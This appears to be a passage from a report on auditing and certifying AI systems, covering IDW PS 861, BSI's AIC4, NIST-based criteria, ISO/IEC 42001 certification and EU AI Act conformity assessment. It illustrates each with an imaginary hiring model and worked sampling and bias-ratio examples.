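The audit starts from management's description of the system. Jakoby stresses that the auditor should check whether the description is complete and up to date, and whether a knowledgeable outsider could understand it. Suppose the hiring company describes its monthly retraining in detail but leaves out a setting that lets customers give extra weight to certain universities. The description could mislead even if every sentence in it were true. According to Rödl & Partner's *The EU AI Act in conjunction with IDW PS 861* (2024), the auditor also examines an explanation from the company's legal representatives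 and assesses the system against criteria that include ethical and legal requirements, traceability, IT security and performance.

The company sets the system's objectives. They come from its strategic goals and take ethical values and legal requirements into account, according to *AI in Business* (2025) by Rödl & Partner, a German audit and advisory firm that offers these audits. One seller might want its model to find 80 percent of the candidates whom experienced recruiters would shortlist, and another might settle for 60 percent. Both could have sound controls for reaching their own target, so a customer comparing the two reports needs to see the targets.

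PS 861 divides an AI system into five components. The controls in the table follow Rödl & Partner's account, and the tests illustrate what an auditor could do at the hiring company.

| Component | Controls the auditor looks for | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, compliance and monitoring | An AI strategy, documented responsibilities, a process for correcting weaknesses, a signal when a human must step in | Choose several weaknesses that staff reported in 2025 and find out who corrected them, and when |
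| Data | Rules for checking where data comes from and whether it is suitable, and for recording changes | Trace the applications in one training set back to the customer that supplied them |
| Algorithms and models | Traceable decisions, accuracy that suits the use, attention to fairness, approval of manual changes, set conditions for learning during live use | Find a retraining in which an engineer removed a variable, and look for the test results and approval |
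| Application | Legal and ethical checks at purchase, and release controls that admit only approved versions | Compare the versions running at ten customers with the approved versions |
| IT infrastructure | Access controls, malware protection, physical security, backups | Try to alter a model file from an account that has no permission to do so |

An auditor can connect several of these tests by working backwards from one release. The version a customer is running should match the one the reviewer approved. The approval should refer to test results for that version, and the results should refer to a saved copy of the training data. If the company overwrites its training data every month, the auditor can still confirm that somebody approved the release, but cannot repeat the test that the approval was based on.

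Rödl & Partner expects continuous development in live operation to take place under clearly defined conditions. For the hiring company's monthly retraining, these might include a limit on how far scores may move between versions, a test on fresh applications and a way to restore last month's copy. An auditor would check that the conditions exist and then look for a month in which retraining broke one of them, because the company's response would be better evidence than eleven months in which nothing went wrong.

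The standard covers a broad list of topics, and Rödl & Partner calls it comprehensive, but the list contains no figures. The examples of what to monitor in daily use are response time and system stability. A model can be quick and stable while its scores for one group of applicants get steadily worse, so someone has to add a measure that would detect this.

A PS 861 report follows ISAE 3000, but a buyer still has to check whether the auditor tested the controls in operation. For PS 860, IDW's standard for other IT audits, Rödl & Partner's *IDW PS 860* draws this distinction, which is much like the one between Type 1 and Type 2 reports.

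### The German catalogue for AI cloud services

Germany's cybersecurity agency, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), published the *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* in 2021. It covers cloud services that use machine learning, from development to operation, and extends C5, BSI's general catalogue for cloud security. For example, C5 requires a provider to manage its risks systematically, and AIC4 adds that the provider must consider attacks specific to AI. Customers therefore need the audit reports for both C5 and AIC4.

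A hiring model that runs in the cloud could fall within AIC4, but an AIC4 report would not cover discrimination, even though "bias" is one of the catalogue's headings. BSI's guidance page, *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, explains that the agency has no mandate to comment on ethical or moral issues, and that AIC4 considers bias only where it affects information security.

The provider also has a good deal of influence over what some of the criteria require. For explainability, AIC4 requires the provider to analyse how far users need explanations of the model's output and to take suitable measures if they do, so a provider that finds little need has little to do. BSI requires the audit report to document the analysis, the measures and their limits so that customers can judge them, but this helps only customers who read the report. BSI warns that the existence of a report does not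 mean a service's robustness, data quality or bias is appropriate for a particular use.

Using AIC4 is voluntary, and no certification procedure exists for it. BSI neither chooses the auditors nor sees their reports. It has announced that it will not update the catalogue while international work on test criteria continues, although on the same page it still promises to cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, in a future revision. C5:2026 has replaced the 2020 version of the underlying catalogue, according to heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more*, so an auditor using AIC4 today has to work out how the 2021 supplement fits C5:2026.

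BSI has turned to catalogues for particular sectors. According to *New BSI Criteria Catalogues*, by the security consultancy usd AG, the finance catalogue translates the AI Act's abstract requirements into a testing framework for banks and links questions about procedures to technical tests.

### Turning the NIST framework into criteria

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework has four functions. Govern covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities and culture. Map covers working out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Measure covers assessing and tracking those risks, and Manage covers deciding which to deal with first and acting on them. Each function lists outcomes that an organisation should try to achieve. Using the framework is voluntary, and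 NIST set no pass mark.

Outcome 2.11 under Measure is that the organisation evaluates fairness and bias, as identified under Map, and documents the results. A company that compared the average scores of men and women once, in 2023, and filed a page of figures could claim this outcome, and so could a company that tests every release for eight groups and holds back any version that does badly. By ICAEW's test, the outcome is too vague to use alone. An attestation that a company is "aligned with" the NIST framework, like the one Workday advertises, therefore depends on how somebody filled in the details of such outcomes.

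The hiring company and its auditor could fill them in like this:

| Element | Criterion for the hiring model |
|---|---|
| Metric | The impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group, calculated separately for each customer from its last 12 months of applications, for groups with at least 200 applications |
| Threshold | 0.80; below this, the company does not release the version unless the owner has approved a written justification |
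| Frequency | Before every release of a retrained copy |
| Owner | The head of compliance, who does not report to the head of data science |
| Evidence | The test data, the ratios, the version number and the dated approval, which the company keeps for three years |

An auditor can test this by taking a random sample of releases from the log, recalculating each one's ratios from the saved data, and checking that the test came before the release. If a ratio is below 0.80, the auditor also checks for a justification that has the right signature and is dated before the release. Two competent auditors ought to get nearly the same result, which was impossible with NIST's wording.

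### Where judgement enters

The new criterion is precise, but someone had to choose every part of it. The impact ratio here counts how often each group scores above the median. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to one customer and half of each sex score above the median, so the ratio is a perfect 1. The customer interviews only the 200 applicants with the highest scores, and the model puts 140 men and 60 women among them. At that cut-off, the rate is 6 percent for women and 14 percent for men:

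$$\frac{60/1000}{140/1000} \approx 0.43$$

Both ratios are correct, but the model passes easily on one and fails badly on the other. The ratio it fails is closer to what happens to applicants. ICAEW describes the same difficulty with customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases.

The level at which the company calculates the ratio also matters. Suppose that all 100 customers receive equal numbers of applications from men and women. At 90 of them, half of the men and half of the women score above the customer's median. At the other ten, 62.5 percent of men and 37.5 percent of women do, a ratio of 0.6. If the company pools all the applications, the ratio is 0.95, which hides the serious problem at those ten customers.

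Calculating the ratio separately for each customer creates a different problem, because results for small groups vary widely by chance. Suppose each customer has one group of 40 applicants, and the model gives each applicant an even chance of scoring above the median. Fewer than 16 of the 40 will do so about 8 percent of the time, which puts the ratio below 0.80 if half of the comparison group score above the median. With 1,200 retrainings a year, about 92 would produce false alarms. With groups of 200, the expected number falls to about two. A minimum group size of 200 is therefore statistically sensible, but it also excludes any group with fewer than 200 applications from the test, and a company that knows where its model is weak could choose a minimum that leaves those groups out.

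The justification is the weakest part, because the threshold hardly restrains anyone if the head of compliance can accept "business need" as a reason. The criterion should at least list the acceptable reasons and require the company to tell the affected customer.

The company knows the most and has the most to gain from a favourable definition. Its data scientists can try several metrics on last year's data before proposing one. The auditor, whom the company pays, may be reluctant to insist on a harder test. A customer, such as an employer worried about discrimination claims, may also prefer a test that the model will pass. Job applicants have the most at stake but usually no part in the discussion. The company could reduce suspicion by committing to a criterion before it looks at any results, and by publishing the ratios at both cut-offs along with the verdict.

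### A prototype built at Carnegie Mellon

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few published trials of a complete procedure of this kind. The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon University, consider the NIST framework and similar guidance too broad and intended mainly for internal use. They wanted a procedure that an outsider could follow from the first idea for a system to its monitoring in use. NIST and the accounting firm PwC helped to fund the work, PwC through a research centre it sponsors.

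The procedure has four tools. A responsibility matrix sets out how much each of six groups, from leaders and developers to users and affected communities, takes part in each stage of a system's life. An interview guide supplies questions for each group. The assessor then grades the system on a maturity matrix, which covers 41 topics in five stages. Each topic gets one grade for the process and one for the outcome, on a scale of Lagging, Basic, Intermediate and Industry-Leading. The assessor uses a report template to convert the 82 grades into an overall rating from 1 to 4 and to add recommendations.

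The lowest grades decide the rating. A single Lagging grade limits its stage, and so the whole system, to at most a 2, which means the system falls short of baseline expectations. To get a 4, a system needs at least Intermediate on every topic. If the assessor cannot grade a topic for lack of access, the rating is 1. A company therefore cannot offset a bad bias test with 81 good grades, but a gap in the paperwork also lowers the rating as much as a gap in the plan for shutting down a harmful model.

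The grades are less exact than the rules for combining them. A team is graded Basic if it has documented "some" of its processes, Intermediate if it has documented "most" and Industry-Leading if it has documented "all". Two assessors could easily disagree about where "some" ends and "most" begins, which is a problem of reliability in the IAASB's sense. Several experts the researchers consulted also expected judgements to vary between assessors.

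The researchers tried the procedure on two systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents, which a large private firm had already shut down. They interviewed four people who had worked on it. The other, still in testing, was a tool to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. They interviewed seven people about it, including three users.

The interviews turned up problems that a test of the model would have missed. A manager said the tagging tool came from pressure to show that the business was doing something with AI, though there was little evidence that the project was feasible. One of its designers described "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a user wanted to know how the model affected the people it served but could find no concrete information. Three successive teams had worked on that model, and some of the knowledge had left with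 them. In a case like this, an auditor who arrives at the end of the project may find that nobody can explain the early decisions.

But the researchers examined no data, models or documents in either pilot, and tested only the interview half of their procedure, not the outcome half. Under their own rules, an assessor with so little access would have to give both systems a 1. They had also used the first pilot to design the maturity matrix and then applied it to the same system, so its good fit there was to be expected. Nobody from the communities affected by the housing tool took part.

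Six experts in auditing and governance gave their opinions of the procedure after a presentation of about ten minutes. Most found it sound and easy to learn. One thought it too general, another thought it less applicable to general-purpose AI, and a lawyer at a car manufacturer could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to it. Kim and colleagues describe their evidence as exploratory and say that a proper test of effectiveness would need a randomised study that follows organisations over time.

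An accountant would object to some of the design. The template gives an opinion as of a single date and doesn't state a level of assurance or a period covered. The researchers define a third party as someone outside the team that builds and runs the system, which would include a company's own internal auditors, although the template does require independence from the organisation. They also want assessors to recommend improvements and check later whether the company has made them, and two of the experts urged a continuing partnership. This could make systems better, but assessors may end up assessing their own advice, and the IAASB lists self-review among the threats to a practitioner's independence.

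### The case for adding to a framework, and the easy yardstick

Accountants who work on AI argue that some tailoring is unavoidable. Richard Jackson, who leads AI assurance at the accounting firm EY, told the Journal of Accountancy that auditors use external frameworks but have to add to them, either alone or with the software's developers. People can tolerate far more error from a program that books holidays than from one that performs heart surgery, and different parts of a framework matter for each. Danielle Supkis Cheek of Caseware, which makes accounting software, describes a "scope negotiation" before the work begins. In it, the seller considers what risks its AI creates and which of them it is trying to control, and the answers help determine the criteria.

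Both speakers work for companies that profit from such engagements, and the magazine belongs to the accounting profession. Their argument is still sound, because nobody could have tested the hiring model against NIST's sentence about bias without deciding what to measure and how often. Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models* similarly argues that auditors can already do useful work with a structured, risk-based approach, without waiting for the harmonised standards under the AI Act.

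A client who negotiates the scope can negotiate an easy one. Supkis Cheek expects many narrow criteria, specific to an industry or a technology, to become best practice if the United States does not write its own standards soon. A seller could then choose among those criteria.

The IAASB's rules give the auditor some grounds to object to a client's choice of criteria or scope. Criteria must be neutral, and criteria designed for one engagement are unsuitable if they produce a misleading report. When a client wants a report on only part of its activities, the IAASB suggests that the auditor consider whether the client is leaving out more significant activities with worse results. If the hiring company asked for a report on bias at only the 90 customers with good results, the auditor should ask about the other ten.

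These rules prevent concealment better than they prevent low standards. Suppose the company sets its threshold at 0.60 and prints the figure on the first page of the report. One auditor might refuse because the criteria leave out something customers care about, but another might accept because the report hides nothing. The company would then receive a clean opinion for meeting a standard that few customers would have chosen. Using an established standard is only a partial safeguard, because PS 861 lets the company set the objectives and AIC4 lets the provider judge the need for explanations.

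Buyers are better placed to raise the standard. The IAASB allows intended users to help determine what an engagement must cover, and specific users can agree on their own criteria. If the hiring company's larger customers jointly asked for a test at the interview cut-off, with a threshold of 0.80 and no exceptions without their consent, the company could hardly offer them a report based on easier criteria. A single small employer lacks this influence and has to rely on reading the criteria.

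### What an attestation of development and maintenance can establish

If the auditor has tested the new bias criterion along with controls over data, retraining and release, and gives reasonable assurance, the conclusion might read: "In our opinion, the controls described by management over the development and maintenance of the hiring model were suitably designed and operated effectively, in all material respects, from 1 January to 31 December 2025, measured against the criteria in the appendix." The table compares this conclusion with what the company's sales staff might want to tell customers.

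| Claim | Does the conclusion support it? |
|---|---|
| "We had a working process for testing releases for bias in 2025." | Yes, if the auditor tested that control over the whole year |
| "Every version we released had an impact ratio of at least 0.80." | No, because the owner could approve exceptions and the criterion left out small groups |
| "Our model is fair." | No; it could meet the criterion and still favour men among the applicants who get interviews |
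| "Our model is safe to rely on." | No; a company can follow its procedures and miss a fault that they do not cover |
| "We comply with the NIST framework." | No; the auditor examined only the outcomes that the company had turned into criteria |
| "You will get the same standard in 2026." | No; the period has ended, and the company may since have changed its staff, its model or the control |

The first claim is useful because testing the finished model would not reveal whether the company can trace its training data, who may approve a release, or what happens after a bad result. All three matter to a customer who plans to use the model for several years, since they affect future versions.

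Even the first claim holds only for the company's customers as a group, not for each of them. At a materiality level of 5 percent, up to 60 of the year's 1,200 releases could have gone out untested. One customer's copies account for only 12 releases. If the company had skipped the test for all 12, a random sample of 59 releases would have missed every one of them about 55 percent of the time, leaving the auditor no reason to qualify the opinion. A customer can find out whether its own releases were tested by asking the company for the 12 test records.

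## Certifying an organisation: ISO/IEC 42001

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 is much broader and much less detailed than those 12 test records, which concern one customer's copies of one model. It certifies that an organisation has a management system for AI, meaning the policies, roles, processes and records by which it directs its AI work, and that this system meets the standard. The standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI.

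The standard specifies what an organisation must decide and record, but leaves most of the decisions to the organisation. It sets no maximum error rate or minimum impact ratio. It also does not mandate specific AI controls, according to *ISO/IEC 42001*, Google Cloud's page about its own certificate.

### What the organisation has to do

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. The examples in the table come from the imaginary hiring company.

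| Clause | What the organisation must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Work out its role, whose needs matter and where the management system's boundaries lie | Decide whether a new interview chatbot falls inside the system |
| 5. Leadership | Have top management set an AI policy and assign responsibilities | Make the head of compliance responsible for bias |
| 6. Planning | Assess risks and impacts, choose controls and set objectives | Decide what to do if a retraining lowers women's scores |
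| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and records | Train the second data scientist to review retrainings |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans and the risk and impact assessments | Review each retraining before release |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, run internal audits and report to top management | Count the releases that skipped review |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and remove their causes | Appoint a deputy reviewer |

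Clause 6 matters most to an outsider. The organisation first sets its own criteria for which risks it will accept. It then identifies its risks, estimates the likelihood of each and its consequences for the organisation, individuals and society, and compares the results with its criteria. Repeated assessments should give consistent and comparable results, but ISO/IEC does not prescribe a scale or a cut-off.

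A separate impact assessment covers the consequences for people, including those of foreseeable misuse. The hiring company sells its scores as an aid to recruiters, but it can foresee that a busy customer will reject everyone below a certain score without reading the applications. A good applicant might be denied a job this way without any loss to the company, so a risk assessment that counted only the company's losses would miss the harm.

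The organisation then chooses controls. Annex A of the standard lists reference controls, and the final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), has headings for 38 of them in nine groups. These controls include recording where data came from, keeping event logs, testing and validating the system, and giving people a way to report concerns. The organisation must compare its own controls with the list, but it can leave out listed controls and add others.

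The organisation records its choices in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives a reason for each inclusion or exclusion. The hiring company might exclude the control on suppliers because it builds its own model, but an auditor should question this if the company buys test data or rents computing power.

Management must also approve the plan for dealing with the risks and accept whatever risk is left. A company can therefore keep a known risk if the right manager has agreed to it. Controls also do not always work, since ISO/IEC notes that they "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

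### From application to certificate

Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* explains that ISO/IEC 42001 does not contain the rules for its own certification. Those are in ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers management systems of every kind, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds rules for AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) from NABCB, India's accreditation board for certification bodies, reproduces most of both as a checklist for certifiers that want accreditation.

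The first step is to agree the scope. The company seeking certification proposes which activities, products and sites the certificate will cover, and the certifier must make sure that the scope leaves out no significant process or risk. The company's role also affects what the certificate covers. *ISO 42001 2023 Customer Guidance* (2025), from the certification body ISOQAR, includes a sample scope for a company "acting as an AI User" of a cloud platform. A certificate with that wording would cover how the company manages the AI it uses, but not how it builds models.

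The certifier also asks whether the company will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the auditors need that material for an adequate audit, the audit cannot go ahead until the company grants access. But the certifier may decide that the auditors don't need it, so a certificate does not prove that they examined the code or the data.

In Stage 1, the auditors mainly study documents, including the AI policy, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability. They assess how the company has designed its management system and whether it is ready for a full audit. They also point out anything that could become a nonconformity, which is a failure to meet a requirement. If the hiring company has never done an impact assessment, the auditors will raise that now, and the company may have to postpone the next stage.

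In Stage 2, the auditors check whether the company does what its documents describe. They interview staff, watch them work and inspect records. At the hiring company, they might ask a data scientist to show how she approved the March retraining of one customer's model, and compare her account with the release log.

The auditors work from samples, which must be "appropriate", but the rules on NABCB's checklist set no sample size or confidence level. If 120 of the year's 1,200 retrainings had no review, an auditor who picked ten at random would miss all of them about 35 percent of the time. With a sample of 59 releases, the number the accountant drew, that chance falls to about 0.2 percent. A certification auditor could also draw 59, but a reader of the certificate cannot tell whether the auditor did.

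If the auditors find an unreviewed release, they record a nonconformity against a specific requirement and describe the evidence. They must not suggest the cause or the solution, which the company has to work out for itself. If, for example, nobody reviewed releases while the reviewer was on holiday, the company could correct the failure by reviewing the missed releases and remove the cause by appointing a deputy.

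Before granting a certificate, the certifier must accept the company's plan for correcting each nonconformity and, if the nonconformity is major, verify the correction. If it cannot verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months of the end of Stage 2, the auditors must repeat Stage 2. A company can therefore receive a certificate while it still has minor failures to correct. The audit report describes these failures, but it goes to the company and is normally confidential.

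People who did not carry out the audit make the certification decision. The certificate normally lasts three years, and the certifier returns for surveillance audits in the first and second years. The first must take place within 12 months of the decision. The certifier need not review the whole management system at each surveillance audit, but must always check internal audits, earlier nonconformities, complaints, changes and how the company advertises its certificate. The company must report major changes without delay, and the certifier may visit at short notice to investigate a complaint.

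A renewal audit before the end of the third year covers all the requirements again. If the company persistently or seriously fails to meet them, or refuses an audit, the certifier must suspend the certificate. If the company does not fix the problem in time, usually within six months, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

Certifiers of any management system must be competent and impartial. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (ISO/IEC, 2025) defines these duties more specifically for AI.

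Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, at least one year's experience with AI systems, 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience of auditing management systems. One year is not long for someone who has to judge how a company tests a hiring model, so the team as a whole must have the technical knowledge the scope calls for, including bias, data quality and software development. If there are signs of serious harm to people, the team must also be able to trace them to the relevant part of the management system. During a transition period that can last until the end of 2027, team leaders may count information-security audits in place of the AI audits they would otherwise need.

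The certifier has to calculate the audit time by a set method. It can divide the hours among the team but cannot reduce the total, and it must add time to evaluate corrections when needed. This makes it harder for certifiers to compete by offering shorter audits.

The certifier may not advise its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It cannot do their internal audits, even under another name, or outsource the certification audit. Before the audit, it may do only the work needed to settle the scope and check whether the client is ready. The accounting firm BDO USA offers both readiness assessments and certification audits, according to BDO's *Third Party Attestation* (2025). If it sold both to one client, it would have to keep the readiness assessment within that limit. Under these rules, the client still chooses and pays the certifier.

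ISO and IEC published these rules in July 2025. Google Cloud had announced its certificate in December 2024 (Manfra, 2024), and Anthropic followed in January 2025, so auditors completed both initial audits before the rules were final. Certifiers have since been gaining accreditations for AI work. The British Standards Institution (BSI, 2026) obtained its third in March 2026.

The rules apply only to audits of management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. In ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025), Esther Mallowah, the institute's head of technology policy, warns that people sometimes mistake the rules for a standard for AI audits in general.

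### Anthropic's certificate

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, is one of the best-known holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Anthropic (2025) announced on 13 January 2025 that it had obtained accredited certification for its AI management system. Schellman Compliance, LLC, an ANAB-accredited certifier, issued the certification. The legal entity is Anthropic, PBC, according to an industry register entry, the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025). The entry was created or renewed on 21 October 2025 and was still in the register about a year later.

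On the normal three-year cycle, the certificate would last until about the start of 2028, and the first surveillance audit would be due within a year of the certification decision. Neither the announcement nor the register entry shows whether that audit took place or what it found. A buyer can check the certificate's current status in the certifier's client directory, which Schellman's *ISO Business Policy* describes.

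The announcement does not name the products that the certificate covers, or specify whether the scope includes training new models, releasing them to customers or both. On its support site, Anthropic lists the certificate in an article about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the service through which other companies build on its models. The article refers users of the consumer versions to a different page. The certificate may still cover those versions, but a buyer should not assume so. The certificate itself has to define its scope, and Anthropic makes it available through its online Trust Center.

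Under the rules NABCB reproduces, a certificate must give the holder, the scope, the dates, the standard, the certifier and the version of the statement of applicability. It need not list the controls the holder excluded, the nonconformities the auditors found or the results of any test on a model, all of which a buyer would want to know.

Anthropic describes its certificate as "independent validation" of a framework that includes "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended". The certificate supports the claim that Anthropic has processes for testing and monitoring, but it does not establish that the models behave as intended, because it certifies the organisation rather than its models.

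Some certifiers print such a warning on the certificate. EY CertifyPoint (2026) has certified quality management at Google's cloud business since 2021, under a different ISO standard. It explains on the certificate that, because the assessment relies on samples, the document does not express "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization". It also states that the certificate does not authorise the holder to label products or services, and every ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must now include that statement.

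Other holders have been less careful about this distinction. Sendbird, which sells customer-service software, announced that its "AI agent is ISO 42001 certified", and Red Hat said the same of its OpenShift AI platform. Google Cloud's page describes its cloud platform, its Workspace software and the Gemini app as certified. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, holders must not imply that the certifier has certified a product. The companies probably mean that the product falls within the scope of a certified management system, which is a much weaker claim. Oracle is clearer, naming a legal entity, Oracle America, Inc., as the certificate holder.

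A developer may also hold certificates for other standards. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists four ISO/IEC standards for security and privacy but not ISO/IEC 42001. The company may or may not hold that certificate. According to OpenAI's trust portal, its information-security certificate covers its API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. It does not cover an employee's use of a personal ChatGPT account at work.

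### Can a certified company release a biased model?

The hiring company can be certified, without deceiving anyone, even if its system's impact ratio is below 0.80. Suppose its risk criteria treat a ratio of 0.70 as acceptable. It tests every release, records the ratios, and has management approve the remaining risk. One release scores 0.72. The auditors can confirm that the company followed its process, and nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 requires a ratio of 0.80. They could object if the company had overlooked a law that applies to it, because its policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements. But NABCB's checklist states that a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

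A company with a stricter threshold can also release a biased model if its test doesn't detect the bias. In the earlier example, the model had a perfect ratio at the median but a ratio of 0.43 among applicants who got interviews. Auditors of the management system might notice that the company tests at the wrong cut-off, especially if they have worked in recruitment. But they do not have to run the test themselves, and a sample of well-kept review records would look fine.

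The audit does cover some evidence of how models behave. Annex A includes controls on testing and monitoring AI systems, and BDO's presentation recommends that companies set acceptable error rates and test for fairness. An auditor who samples these controls will read test results, but will use them to judge the company's testing rather than the models themselves. Certifiers also treat checking a model as a separate job. For example, *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2025) by KPMG, which issues these certificates, discusses model validation in its own chapter.

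Supporters of certification can reply that a test of the model goes out of date sooner than a certificate. At the hiring company, that happens at the next monthly retraining. A company with a working management system will test each new version and make someone responsible for stopping the release if the result is bad. The certifier returns each year to review changes and complaints, which nobody does after a single test. ISO/IEC gives special attention to systems that keep learning during use, for which a single test would be least useful.

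This is a good argument for the management system, but it supports the certificate only if the company has chosen demanding controls. Two companies can hold identical certificates even if one blocks any release with a ratio below 0.80 and the other only records the ratio. Surveillance does not remove that difference, because the auditors check the same controls against the same criteria. The hiring company will also have released about 1,200 new versions between annual visits.

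A buyer can learn more than the certificate shows by asking for the version of the statement of applicability that it names. ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to make their necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate", which gives the buyer some grounds for asking. If the statement lists only "AI system verification and validation", the buyer should ask for the metric, the threshold and the latest results for its own copy of the model.

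Certifiers also suggest that the certification process improves the AI systems themselves. KPMG lists better quality and reliability among the benefits, without giving figures. Comparing certified and uncertified companies would not prove this. Suppose 4 percent of certified sellers and 8 percent of uncertified ones receive a justified discrimination complaint in a year. If the certified sellers' rate was also 4 percent before they applied, careful companies sought certificates and the certificates changed nothing. A convincing study would follow similar companies from before certification and measure what happened to those that applied.

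Certificates under older standards, such as ISO 9001 for quality, ISO 14001 for environmental management and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, have a longer record to study. But even a clear link between these certificates and better results would be only indirect evidence for AI, where errors can be harder to detect than defective parts in a factory. For example, an applicant whom a model wrongly ranks low may never find out.

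### Using the standard for an attestation report

An accountant can assess a client against ISO/IEC 42001 without issuing a certificate. The client would state that its management system met specified requirements of the standard during 2025, and the accountant would gather evidence and give a conclusion on that statement under ISAE 3000 or its American equivalent.

As with the NIST framework, the company and the accountant would first need to turn the relevant clauses and the statement of applicability into specific criteria, such as "a second data scientist reviews every retraining before release". The accountant could then test that control over the year.

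Readers learn different things from a certificate and an accountant's report. Suppose three of the 59 releases in the accountant's sample had no review. A certification auditor who found the same three might record a minor nonconformity, accept the company's plan to correct it and recommend a certificate that does not mention them. The accountant would have to decide whether the failures were material. If they were, the accountant would qualify the opinion, and a report that set out the detailed tests could also list the three exceptions.

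However, the 2025 report doesn't include yearly visits from a certifier, and nobody can suspend it if the company stops reviewing its retrainings. A large buyer with staff who can interpret exceptions would probably learn more from the report. A small employer may prefer a certificate whose status it can look up, as long as it also checks the certificate's scope.

A buyer cannot tell from a provider's job title which document they will get. At BDO, for example, the team that carries out certification audits is called Third Party Attestation. An outside firm can also measure a company against the standard without issuing either a certificate or an accountant's conclusion. In late 2023, around the time the standard came out, Google hired the security firm Coalfire to assess Vertex AI, its platform for building AI applications. Google Cloud later published Coalfire's comment that its AI principles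 provided "a mature foundation for AI development". That comment is a favourable professional opinion, but a buyer cannot treat it as a certificate or an accountant's conclusion without seeing one of those documents.

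## Certifying a product: the EU AI Act and the lesson of the PIP implants

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is voluntary and covers an organisation. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires a product assessment for systems it classifies as high-risk. The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, the provider must show that the system meets requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act calls this conformity assessment.

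The method comes from EU product law, which has long applied it to toys, lifts and medical devices. Some makers may assess their own products, but others must hire a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated to assess products. Many notified bodies are private firms, and the makers choose and pay them. One of them, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, approved the quality system of a French company that was filling breast implants with industrial silicone. The court cases that followed are a good test of how much such an approval is worth.

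### Who needs an outside assessor

The Act classes two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first covers uses in eight areas listed in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The second covers AI in products already subject to the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. *Article 43*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, assigns a route to each group. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since amended the route for products.

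| System | Route | Does an outside body take part? |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as face recognition at a stadium gate | The provider may choose between the two routes if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise it needs a notified body | Sometimes |
| The other seven areas of Annex III, including hiring | The provider's internal control | No |
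| Products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts | The procedure in the product's own law, with the AI requirements added | It depends on the product's law |

The imaginary hiring company therefore assesses itself. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the procedure. The company first checks that its quality management system meets Article 17 of the Act. It then examines its own technical documentation to see whether the model meets the requirements. Finally, it checks that its development process and its monitoring after sale match that documentation. If it is satisfied, it signs a declaration and puts the CE marking on the product.

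ISO/IEC calls this a first-party attestation, or declaration. An employer who sees a CE marking on a hiring tool knows that the seller claims to comply and is legally answerable for the claim. The employer can also see whether a notified body took part, because the body's identification number then follows the marking.

The figure of seven in eight areas does not measure how many products each area contains. But those seven include software that marks exams, scores borrowers and helps to decide asylum claims, and none of it needs an outside certificate. The hiring company cannot choose the notified-body route, because the Act requires providers in these areas to follow internal control. It can still hire an accountant or obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but neither replaces its own assessment. National authorities can investigate the company once its product is on sale.

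The Commission can extend the notified-body route to the seven areas without a new law. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. For now, biometrics is the only area of Annex III where a notified body can assess a system. Even there, a public supervisory authority does the assessment instead if police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions are going to use the system.

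Makers of products under Annex I may also avoid outside assessment in some cases. The Omnibus confirms that adding high-risk AI to a product does not in itself oblige the maker to use a notified body. If the product's own law lets makers assess themselves when they follow harmonised standards, they can still do so, provided they have also applied standards or Commission specifications covering all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

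### What a notified body examines

Suppose another company sells a system that compares the faces of people entering a football stadium with photographs of banned supporters. It applies to a notified body, which follows *Annex VII*, again in the European Commission's edition. The application contains the technical documentation, a description of the quality management system and a list of the AI systems it covers. The company must also declare that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, which stops it from trying several at once and choosing the most lenient.

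The notified body decides whether the quality management system satisfies Article 17 and whether the documentation shows that the AI system meets the Act's requirements. For the second decision, it can have full access to the training, validation and testing data, as far as it needs them. It can also demand more evidence or more tests. If it is not satisfied with the company's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself, "as appropriate".

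For example, the notified body could ask for a larger test if the company's test set contained only 50 older women. A system that wrongly flags 1 in 100 older women would produce no false alarms in a test of that size about 60 percent of the time.

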